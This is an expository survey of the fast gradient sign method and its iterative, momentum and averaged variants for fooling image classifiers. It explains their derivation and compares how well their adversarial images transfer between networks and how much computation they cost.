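# One-step, iterative, momentum and averaged variants of the fast gradient sign method: transferability and cost

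## Transfer attacks and how their success and cost are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for a person to notice made image classifiers mislabel images they had labelled correctly. Some of the altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produces such images with little computation, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It changes every pixel once, by a fixed small amount, in whichever direction raises the model's error. Later variants take several smaller steps, combine each step's direction with those of earlier steps (momentum), or average the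 directions found at several nearby images. Most of these variants are meant to fool models that the attacker cannot inspect, so researchers compare how often they do so and how much computation they need.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Models trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes. The loss, J(x, y), measures how badly the output on image x fits the true label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.9 for the true class gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

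An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of the input image, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attack needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes it, just as it computes the gradients used in training. The image goes forward through the network to produce the loss, and a backward pass then computes derivatives layer by layer back to the pixels. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, one forward and one backward pass yield all 268,203 entries.

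The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where x is the original image, x' the altered one, and the expression in double bars is the largest change to any single pixel value. The bound ε is the perturbation budget. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, pose the problem in this form and set ε to 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. (Papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 16/255.) Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, add a second constraint that keeps every value of x' between 0 and 255, so that the result is still an image.

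Szegedy and colleagues had searched for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. For transfer, Demontis and colleagues prefer to fix a limit on the size of the change, because an attack that uses the full limit pushes the image further into the wrong class, and images that one model misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to fool another. A fixed limit also makes attacks comparable. Dong and colleagues leave minimum-change methods out of their experiments because those methods cannot hold the perturbation to a given size.

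Every attack in this family uses the sign function and clipping. The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into +1 and each negative entry into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. This discards the magnitudes, but the attacker mainly needs to know which way to move each pixel, because the constraint limits each one separately. With ε = 16, a pixel with a weak gradient can move its full 16 units without reducing how far a pixel with a strong gradient can move. Clipping, which *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines separately for each pixel value, brings any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. A pixel value of 100 must therefore end between 84 and 116, and a value of 250 must end between 234 and 255, the top of the scale.

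Random noise of the same size has very little effect by comparison. For small changes, the rise in the loss is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the change times the gradient entry. Changes that follow the sign of the gradient all increase this sum, while changes with random signs mostly cancel, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their expected contribution is zero. If the gradient entries were all about equally large, the aligned changes on a 299-by-299 image would add up to roughly 500 times the typical fluctuation from random signs, because a random sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms. Szegedy and colleagues tested both kinds of change on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly, compared with none after adversarial changes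 of about 0.06.

### Surrogates and victims

Computing ∇ₓJ requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them can attack the model directly, and the share of images that fool it is the white-box success rate. Without them, the attacker computes gradients on a different model, the surrogate, and submits the resulting images to the victim, the model they want to fool. Transferability is the share of these images that fool the victim, also called the black-box success rate.

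Transfer is one of two main ways to attack a model that the attacker cannot inspect. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from attacks that query the victim model repeatedly and use its outputs to refine the image. A pure transfer attack gets no feedback before the final attempt. Their example, from outside vision, is a malware author who cannot run the victim's scanner beforehand.

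In most "black-box" experiments, the attacker knows more than the term suggests. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that nearly all transfer methods have been tested with surrogates trained on the victim's training data, and they keep that assumption in their benchmark. Published transfer rates were therefore measured in a setting that favours the attacker.

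Transfer success depends heavily on the pair of models. Using a linear approximation of the loss, Demontis and colleagues identify three factors: the size of the victim's input gradients, how closely the surrogate's gradients align with them, and how much the surrogate's loss surface varies. Transfer can also be asymmetric. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, images made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while images made on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Gaussian noise stronger than either perturbation fooled neither network.

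A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a victim is robust. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes a common test in which researchers add a defence to a model and then attack it with adversarial images built on the undefended original. The defended model can pass simply because it is now vulnerable to different images.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, as in the maximisation problem above. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label y*, so it lowers J(x', y*) instead. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer to an unseen model. In a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, one team's untargeted images fooled many undefended networks at rates near or above 90%, but the team concluded that its targeted attack did not transfer well (*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018).

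### The usual test bed

Most comparisons of FGSM variants have used nearly the same setting since 2017: 1,000 images from ImageNet or a compatible set, ε = 16, and T = 10 steps for the iterative attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, with a step size of 1.6 so that ten steps add up to ε. Their default surrogate is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

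Transfer attacks are tested on victim models that include convolutional networks with ordinary training, such as VGG-16 and Inception-v3, and vision transformers. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another, so they differ more from a ResNet surrogate than other convolutional networks do. Other victims are protected by defences. Adversarial training mixes adversarial examples into the training data so that the model learns to label them correctly. Ensemble adversarial training, which produced three of the seven models in Dong and colleagues' experiments, also adds examples built on separate models. Input-purifying defences such as HGD, NRP and DiffPure leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the perturbation from the image before classification. Randomised smoothing has the classifier label many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote.

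Adversarial training depends on the perturbations following the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce one digit classifier's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random changes of plus or minus ε to each pixel instead, the error was still 86.2%.

Results obtained under other settings are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues set ε to 8, so that the changes are almost imperceptible, and run every attack for 100 steps. They also apply the victim model's own resizing and cropping to each image, which many earlier papers skipped. For images from a plain iterative attack on ResNet-50, including this step raised the victims' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, so papers that skip it slightly overstate what an attacker would achieve.

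### What counts as a success

Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x'_i \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

Here A is the set of adversarial images, f is the victim model, and the term in brackets is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The formula assumes that the perturbation has not changed what the image shows. Suya and colleagues find this assumption implicit across the attacks they survey.

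If success is measured as the victim's error rate on attacked images, it also counts images that the victim misclassified before the attack. Suppose the victim misclassifies a share b of the clean images, and the attack flips a share s of the rest. If the first group stays misclassified, the measured rate is b + (1 − b)s, which can be high when b is large, even if s is close to zero.

Counting images that the second network would misclassify even without an attack can inflate the measured transfer rate. Kurakin and colleagues built adversarial images on one Inception v3 network, using an iterative attack aimed at the class to which that network gave the lowest probability, and tested them on a second Inception v3 with a different random start. The second network misclassified 32% of all the images, but only 13% of those that the first network had labelled correctly when clean and wrongly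 after the attack. Networks of this type misclassify about 22% of clean images, and 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.13 comes to 0.32. This suggests that about two thirds of the apparent success was there before the attack, although the close agreement is a little lucky because the 13% figure excludes images that the first network, not the second, misclassified when clean.

Filtering can also change the gap between two attacks. On the same pair of networks, 56% of FGSM images transferred with the filter, against 46% for the basic iterative method. Without the filter, the rates were 52% and 51%. FGSM fails on the surrogate more often, and the filter removes those failures from the count by keeping only images that fooled the surrogate.

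The cleaner remedy is to keep only images that the victim classifies correctly before the attack. Dong and colleagues use 1,000 images that all seven of their models classify correctly, so that every error on them follows from the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which studies models that spot manipulated images, filters for each victim separately and computes the success rate over the images that victim classified correctly. Li and colleagues choose 5,000 images that all their victims classify correctly, but report the victims' accuracy instead of a success rate, because a newly added victim would get some of the images wrong and a proper success rate would then need a new set. A shared filter probably also has a drawback, because images that every network gets right are likely to be the easier ones, with more margin for an attack to overcome.

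Wang and colleagues' formula has no such filter, which matters most for the defended victims. Against their adversarially trained model, FGSM scored 40.0%, the plain iterative attack 39.7% and the momentum attack 40.6%. Against HGD, the same attacks scored between 5.9% and 17.9%. When the rate barely changes between attacks, as it does for the adversarially trained model, it probably consists mostly of errors the victim would make without an attack, and so overstates how often the attacks succeed.

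Measured success rates are also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Two attacks tested on the same images are somewhat easier to tell apart than that figure implies, but a one-point lead on a single victim model is weak evidence that one attack transfers better.

### Counting the cost

The natural unit of cost is the gradient computation, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate for one image. FGSM needs one. An iterative attack with T steps needs T, because each step sends the current image through the model again (*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, 2025). Momentum adds none, since it reuses gradients already computed. Variants that average gradients over N sampled points at each step need about T times N. With T = 10 and N = 20, that makes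 200 gradients per image, compared with 10 for the momentum attack and 1 for FGSM.

Papers do not always hold the number of gradient computations fixed when they compare methods. Li and colleagues note that the SI-FGSM and Admix attacks originally averaged gradients over several altered copies of the image, and that other attacks that alter the input would also improve with the same averaging. To save computation, they use only one altered copy per step for every method.

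Counting passes measures computation only coarsely, because a pass through a large surrogate takes more arithmetic than a pass through a small one, and an attack on several surrogates at once needs a gradient from each. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* finds a good deal of redundancy between successive steps, so a step could take less computation than a full gradient if the software reused intermediate results.

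Suya and colleagues prefer to compare attacks by local running time. They argue that a real attacker wants the most successes within a given number of hours, and that comparing attacks at equal numbers of iterations hides how much slower some attacks' iterations are. Counting gradients addresses much of this objection, because a step with N samples counts as N gradients. But it omits work outside the network, such as an elaborate transformation of the image. Running time is a better measure of that work, provided that one group times every attack on the same machine.

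Times from different papers are hard to compare because seconds per image depend on the graphics card, the surrogate, the image size, the batch size and the quality of the code. They also depend on how the gradients are divided among steps. The N gradients within a step are independent, so a card with spare memory can compute them together, but the T steps must run in sequence. The same 200 gradients can therefore take quite different times on two machines, even with identical code.

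## The one-step method

FGSM needs only one gradient because it treats the loss as a linear function of the pixel values. Near the original image x, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$J(x+\eta,\, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

where η_i is the change to pixel value i and g_i is the matching entry of the gradient ∇ₓJ, computed at x. The attacker cannot alter the first term, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while every η_i stays between −ε and +ε.

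The limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term separately too. If g_i is positive, the product g_iη_i grows steadily with η_i, and the best choice is +ε. If g_i is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term equals ε|g_i|. The perturbed image and the predicted loss are therefore

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)), \qquad J(x', y) \approx J(x, y) + \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

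Goodfellow and colleagues derived the attack from this linearisation. The attack does not change pixel values whose gradient is exactly zero, and clipping reduces the change in values close to 0 or 255.

Apart from these two exceptions, every pixel value moves by the full ε, however small its gradient. A linear function on an interval reaches its maximum at one end, so moving a pixel only halfway would lose half of its contribution. Other limits on the perturbation lead to different attacks. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others, and *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) shows that the best attack changes only the entry with the largest absolute gradient. If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the changes are proportional to the gradient itself, as *Multiple Perturbation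 Attack* (2022) explains. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) covers all of these cases with one proof, in which the predicted rise is always ε times some measure of the gradient's size. For a per-pixel limit, that measure is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

### Why a linear approximation works at all

Changes too small to notice can have a large effect because their effects on the loss add up across the image. Suppose the gradient entries of a 299-by-299 colour image average one millionth of a loss unit per pixel level. Moving one pixel value by 16 levels raises the loss by 0.000016, but moving all 268,203 values in the right directions raises it by about 4.3. If the model gave the true class a probability of 90%, that rise would reduce it to about 1%.

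Goodfellow and colleagues began their argument with a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average magnitude of m and each input can change by at most ε, the worst perturbation shifts the output by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. They then argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Engineers choose components such as rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output either zero or their input unchanged, because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

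For logistic regression, a linear model that separates two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, because the loss depends on the image only through one weighted sum and FGSM shifts that sum as far as the budget allows. On handwritten 3s and 7s with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 raised the error of such a model from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM also fooled deeper models. At an ε of 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. In the best-known demonstration, changing pixel values by about one level on the 0-to-255 scale made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, confidently label an image "gibbon" that it had correctly labelled "panda".

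Radial basis function (RBF) networks respond strongly only near particular learned points. One of them misclassified 55.4% of digits perturbed by FGSM, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. This fits the linear account, since an RBF network's response weakens away from the data, so the attack can't keep increasing it by moving the input further in one direction.

Linearity also suggests why the images transfer. Let h be the victim's gradient at x. The same approximation predicts that an FGSM image built on the surrogate raises the victim's loss by

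$$\epsilon \sum_i h_i \,\text{sign}(g_i)$$

Pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign add to this sum, and those where the signs differ subtract from it. To first order, the attack therefore raises the victim's loss whenever the signs agree on pixel values that account for more than half of the victim's total gradient magnitude. The magnitudes of the surrogate's gradient do not affect the sum.

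Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier. To test this, they built FGSM images on a deep network and gave those that fooled it to two shallow models, a linear classifier and an RBF network. When each was also wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Both figures are far above chance for ten digit classes, and the gap between them suggests that a shared linear component accounts for much, but not all, of the agreement.

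Later measurements contradict the stronger claim that networks are linear around an image. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a very large number of regions and bends where they meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured such networks along straight lines from an image and found that the original and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions. The networks were also more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does rule out a single linear region, but FGSM can work without one, because the loss can still rise along most of a path that has many slight bends. Counting the bends does not measure how sharp they are.

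### What happens as ε grows

The approximation gets worse with distance. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step achieves the best possible loss up to an error of order ε². Doubling ε thus doubles the predicted gain but can quadruple the error. A simple model shows the consequence. Write S for the sum of absolute gradient entries, and suppose the loss bends downwards along the FGSM direction with constant curvature c:

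$$J(x') - J(x) = \epsilon S - \tfrac{1}{2} c\,\epsilon^2$$

The loss rises most at ε = S/c. Larger steps raise it less, and steps beyond 2S/c leave it lower than it was at the start. FGSM cannot correct for this because it computes the gradient only at the original image. It also always uses the full perturbation budget, even when a smaller step would have succeeded.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues report a top-1 error of about 63% to 69% on FGSM images from ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32. Increasing the perturbation budget ε sixteenfold therefore changed the error by only a few points. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the true class does not get the highest probability. It includes the roughly 22% of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. If those stay wrong, FGSM causes errors on about 53% to 60% of the images that the network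 had classified correctly.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) also tested FGSM over a wider range of ε on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attack halved the top-1 accuracy of Inception v3 even at ε = 2. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. The late fall is weak evidence of the attack's ability to find weak points in the model, because by then the noise has made the images unrecognisable to people as well. This is one reason the team kept ε at 16 or below in its other experiments.

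Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with ε from 1 to 40 and found that FGSM's success on that same network fell when the perturbation was large, which they attribute to the failure of the linearity assumption. One group's curve is flat where the other's drops. The groups used different images, and Dong and colleagues included only those that all their models classified correctly. Neither result supports the idea that a larger budget reliably helps FGSM against its own surrogate.

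At the usual ε of 16, Dong and colleagues measured white-box success rates of 55.3% to 72.9% on four networks. Wang and colleagues report a lower rate, 49.2%, for ResNet-50. The same images fooled VGG-16, which was not used to make them, 54.6% of the time, though some of those errors would have occurred without an attack. FGSM thus left about half of the images correctly classified by ResNet-50, the model whose gradient it used. Dong and colleagues describe this kind of failure as underfitting, by analogy with a model too simple to fit its training data.

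Transfer success depends on ε quite differently. Dong and colleagues found that FGSM's success against a ResNet-152 victim grew roughly linearly with ε over the same range. Kurakin and colleagues compared ε = 8 with ε = 16 on two Inception v3 networks with different random initializations. For each attack they tried, the number of images that fooled the first network rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the second rose by more than 20%. Some of this growth may occur because more noise makes images harder for any model to classify. An attacker who cares only about transfer still has good reason to use the largest allowed ε. FGSM's images often transfer better than those of the plain iterative attack, although they fool the surrogate less often.

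### Stepping towards the least likely class

FGSM pushes the image away from its true class without choosing where it should go. On ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, the result may be no more than one sled dog mistaken for another. Kurakin and colleagues wanted more drastic errors, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. They therefore aimed for the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, which in a well-trained classifier usually looks nothing like the true one. The one-step version of their attack is

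$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL})), \qquad y_{LL} = \arg\min_y\, p(y \mid x)$$

The sign is negative because the step lowers the loss for the chosen class, here y_LL, as in any targeted attack. The derivation is otherwise the same, and so is the amount of computation, because the least likely class can be read from the forward pass already required to compute the gradient.

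Kurakin and colleagues tested this step on a normally trained Inception v3 and counted any wrong label as an error. Accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% at ε = 2 and 27.2% at both 4 and 8, then rose slightly to 29.5% at 16. A single step can evidently overshoot even when it targets a particular class.

The least-likely-class step also has the advantage of never using the true label. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 87.0% of FGSM images at ε = 16, an effect they call label leaking. The FGSM perturbation depends predictably on the true label, so the network can learn to read the label from the perturbation. High accuracy on FGSM images may therefore mean only that the network recognises the attack. When they used the least-likely-class step in both training and testing, the effect disappeared, and accuracy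 at ε = 16 was 72.0%, below the 77.3% on clean images.

A one-step test is still not sufficient after the leak is removed. A network trained on least-likely-class steps kept about 74% accuracy against the same attack at ε = 16, but only 1.5% against its iterative version. One cause is gradient masking, in which training bends the loss surface close to each image so that the local gradient no longer points towards higher loss further away. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a remedy by Tramèr and colleagues called R+FGSM. It uses part of the allowed perturbation to move each pixel value up or down at random by the same amount, then takes a sign step with the remainder, using the gradient at the new point. This still needs only one gradient. On two adversarially trained networks it succeeded more often than FGSM, and on one of them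 it also beat two steps of the iterative attack. A random step should not improve on following the gradient, so its success is a sign that the gradient at the original image was misleading.

### A two-pixel example

A small example makes it easier to compare FGSM with its variants. Take two pixel values, A and B, and suppose that an attack computes gradients at four successive points with these entries:

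| | First gradient | Second gradient | Third gradient | Fourth gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | +3 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Pixel B | −1 | +3 | +2 | +2 |

In a real attack, each gradient after the first depends on how the earlier steps changed the image, so two methods that take different steps would get different gradients. The example gives every method the same gradients so that any difference in the result comes from how the method uses them.

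FGSM uses only the first column. With ε = 16, it moves A by +16 and B by −16, so if both start at 100, they end at 116 and 84. The linear approximation predicts a rise in the loss of 16 × (3 + 1) = 64, in arbitrary units. Moving both pixels up would give 16 × (3 − 1) = 32. Moving B by only −8, because its gradient is weaker, would give 48 + 8 = 56.

B's first gradient is weak and negative, but the later ones, in the other three columns, are all positive and stronger. If these later gradients are typical of the surrounding region, lowering B by 16 works against the attack over most of that distance.

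## The iterative method and why it transfers less

FGSM cannot respond to the change in pixel B's gradient, because it computes no gradient after leaving the original image. The iterative version, I-FGSM, divides the change into smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* under the name "basic iterative method". Its update is

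$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\right\}$$

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. At each step, the attacker passes the current image x_t through the surrogate, takes the sign of the gradient, moves every pixel value by α in that direction and clips the result.

Each step solves the same linear problem as FGSM, but over a distance of α instead of ε. Because the linear approximation's error grows roughly with the square of the distance, ten steps of a tenth the length together have about a tenth of FGSM's error. This makes I-FGSM much stronger against the model whose gradients it uses. Dong and colleagues measured white-box success rates of 98.6% to 100% for ten-step I-FGSM on four surrogates, compared with at most 72.9% for FGSM.

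Against models other than the surrogate, I-FGSM's nine extra gradient computations often lower the attack's success rate. In the same experiments, FGSM averaged 28.6% and I-FGSM 24.2% over the 12 pairings of a surrogate with a normally trained victim. I-FGSM did better in two of those pairings, both with Inception v3 as the victim. It did worse in all 12 pairings with an adversarially trained victim.

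### Two ways to stay within the budget

An iterative attack can keep each pixel's change within ε by clipping after every step or by setting the step size α to ε/T. With α = ε/T, a pixel changes by at most ε over T steps, even if every step is in the same direction, so clipping is needed only to keep pixel values between 0 and 255.

The choice of α affects how large the final perturbation can be. When α = ε/T, a pixel reaches the limit ε only if all T gradient signs are the same. When α is larger and clipping enforces the limit, a pixel can move in the wrong direction on some steps and still reach it. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 16 this gives 20 steps of one level each, so a pixel can move in the wrong direction twice and still end 16 levels from its original value.

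*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines projected gradient descent (PGD) as the same procedure from a random starting point, with clipping after each step. Projection moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it, which is the same as clipping when each pixel value has a separate limit. The random start usually changes each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and +ε before the first gradient computation. It requires no extra gradient computation, and an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again from a different point.

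### Reversed steps

In the two-pixel example, four steps within a budget of 16 give α = 4. I-FGSM uses only the signs of the four gradients, which are +, −, +, − for pixel A and −, +, +, + for pixel B. Starting from 100, the pixels take these values:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 100 | 104 | 100 | 104 | 100 |
| Pixel B | 100 | 96 | 100 | 104 | 108 |

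Pixel B moves in the direction of most of its gradients, whereas FGSM moved it the wrong way, but it uses only half of its budget. Pixel A does not change. Its four gradients add up to +3, which points to an increase, but the sign function gave its weak negative gradients as much weight as its strong positive ones. With α = 8 and clipping, B would reach its limit of 116, while A would still end at 100.

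If α = ε/T, a pixel value that moves up in k of the T steps ends at a distance of

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{2k}{T} - 1\right)$$

from its original value. Each reversal costs two steps' worth of movement, one for the step lost and one for the step back. With T = 10 and ε = 16, a pixel with one reversal moves 12.8 levels, and one with three reversals moves 6.4.

In practice, the sign of a pixel's step often reverses between iterations. In the 2021 workshop paper *Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?*, Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues measured the average absolute change over all pixel values after ten steps with ε = 16. For I-FGSM it was about 3.2 levels, a fifth of the budget, whereas FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full 16. If a fair coin decided the direction of each step, the average would be 3.9, so the ten signs for a typical pixel agreed no more than they would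 by chance. They attacked three surrogates at once and aimed for a chosen wrong class, so the figure may differ for an untargeted attack on one surrogate.

### Kurakin and colleagues' transfer tests

The claim that multi-step attacks transfer less well than one-step attacks goes back to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Kurakin and colleagues trained four networks independently: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starts, a third with ELU instead of ReLU activations, and an Inception v4. For each pairing, they built adversarial images on one network from 1,000 randomly chosen test images and classified them with both networks. They compared FGSM, the basic iterative method and an iterative attack that steps towards the least likely class.

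They published the results for every pairing, both with and without a filter that keeps only images that fooled the surrogate. Top-5 error is the share of images whose true class is not among the five most probable classes. The averages over the networks at ε = 16 are below.

| | Surrogate's own top-1 error | Other networks' top-1 error | Other networks' top-5 error | Top-1 transfer rate after filtering |
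|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 51% | 26% | 54% |
| Basic iterative method | 76% | 46% | 17% | 39% |
| Iterative, least likely class | over 99% | 31% | 11% | 12% |

FGSM transferred better than the basic iterative method in all 12 pairings, with or without the filter. Its lead in top-1 error was only about 5 percentage points over all images, but the filter tripled it. Top-5 error is more informative because the networks get only about 6% of clean images wrong by that measure, compared with 22% for top-1. FGSM raised the other networks' top-5 error about 20 points above their error on clean images, and the iterative method raised it about 11. The iterative method usually pushed the true class out of the surrogate's top five, but on the other networks the true class often fell from first place and stayed in the top five.

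In these results, the better an attack fooled its surrogate, the worse it transferred. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that this inverse relationship might hold in general, and they recommended one-step attacks against unseen models. The least-likely-class attack is poor evidence for this, however, because it differs from FGSM in its aim as well as its number of steps, and attacks aimed at a particular class transfer badly anyway. The fair comparison would be with a single step towards the least likely class, which the transfer tables leave out.

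The basic iterative method was also surprisingly weak in these tests. It produced error rates of 73% to 79% on its own surrogates, far below the near-perfect rates that Dong and colleagues later obtained with half as many steps. The two implementations evidently behaved differently, so the 5-point gap may not hold for other versions of the attack.

### Changing the number of steps

Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 using 1 to 10 steps and tested the images on Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. I-FGSM with one step is identical to FGSM, so the one-step and ten-step results match the rates in their main comparison. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, I-FGSM's success rate fell from 28.2% to 22.8% on Inception v4, from 26.2% to 19.9% on Inception-ResNet v2, and from 25.3% to 16.2% on ResNet-152. Its success rate on the surrogate, Inception v3, rose from 72.3%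 to 100%. The momentum version, MI-FGSM, kept a high success rate on all three victim models as the number of steps grew.

Two other groups found the same tendency. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet models, reports that I-FGSM usually transfers better with fewer steps. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) extended the range to 20 steps, again from Inception v3 to Inception v4 at ε = 16, and found that several iterative methods succeeded less often on Inception v4 as the number of steps increased.

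Tao and colleagues report the steepest decline. They generated adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception v3, also at ε = 16. I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% at t = 2 and fell to its lowest, 15.5%, at t = 20.

That notation could mean that the curve follows a single 20-step attack, with the image tested after each step, or that each point is a separate attack with its own total T. The step size points fairly clearly to separate attacks. Tao and colleagues set α = ε/T, so each step of a single 20-step attack would be 0.8 levels, and no pixel could have moved more than 1.6 levels after two steps. Such a small change is very unlikely to fool an unseen model more than twice as often as the finished perturbation. In a separate two-step attack, α is 8 levels, and every pixel ends either unchanged or shifted by the full 16. Their main results also give 18.5% for the same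 pair of networks at T = 10, which lies between the two extremes, and they refer to the maximum number of steps when describing a similar plot for other attacks.

The experiment therefore compares two large steps with twenty small ones, so it does not show that steps 3 to 20 damage an image that already transferred well. When α = ε/T, increasing T also reduces α, and these plots cannot separate the two effects.

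The two-step peak shows that a second gradient can improve on FGSM. With α = 8, the second step completes the FGSM change for pixels whose gradient sign is the same after the first step and cancels it for the rest. Some of the cancelled changes probably had no effect on the victim model or even worked against the attack.

In other experiments, more steps improved transfer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used five steps of 5 levels each with ε = 15 and clipped after each step. They tested six networks of three types (ResNet, DenseNet and VGG) on 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly. The iterative attack beat FGSM in 22 of the 30 pairings, often by a wide margin. When one DenseNet was the surrogate for another, the success rate was 38.5% with FGSM and 73.6% with the iterative attack. All eight exceptions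 used a VGG network as the surrogate and a ResNet or DenseNet as the victim.

Wu and colleagues also ran the attack with 100 steps of one level each. Two pairings appear in both sets of results. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, the success rate was 47.6% for FGSM, 58.7% for five steps and 62.2% for 100. From VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, the rates were 19.1%, 15.9% and 24.1%, so 100 steps did better than FGSM even where five steps did worse. The groups of 5,000 images were not necessarily the same, but sampling error would not explain the 8-point difference between five and 100 steps. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) also reports that I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM if it runs for long enough, and that raising α helps too.

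Running more steps gives mixed results for attacks with additional components. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested a momentum attack that also transforms the image at each step, using ten different step sizes. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised success on undefended victims by an average of 6.9%, but success on defended victims rose at first and then fell. Suya and colleagues followed single runs and tested the images after every step. One momentum attack with random resizing went from under 20% success to nearly 80% when run long enough. Success did not always keep rising in their tests, and an attacker without access to the victim cannot know in advance when to stop.

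### Overfitting and local maxima

Most papers attribute the poor transfer of I-FGSM to overfitting. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Similarly, an adversarial image overfits when it exploits peculiarities of the surrogate's weights that other networks lack. Dong and colleagues compare building the image to training, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to generalisation to new data. Kurakin and colleagues had offered overfitting only as a possible explanation, without testing it.

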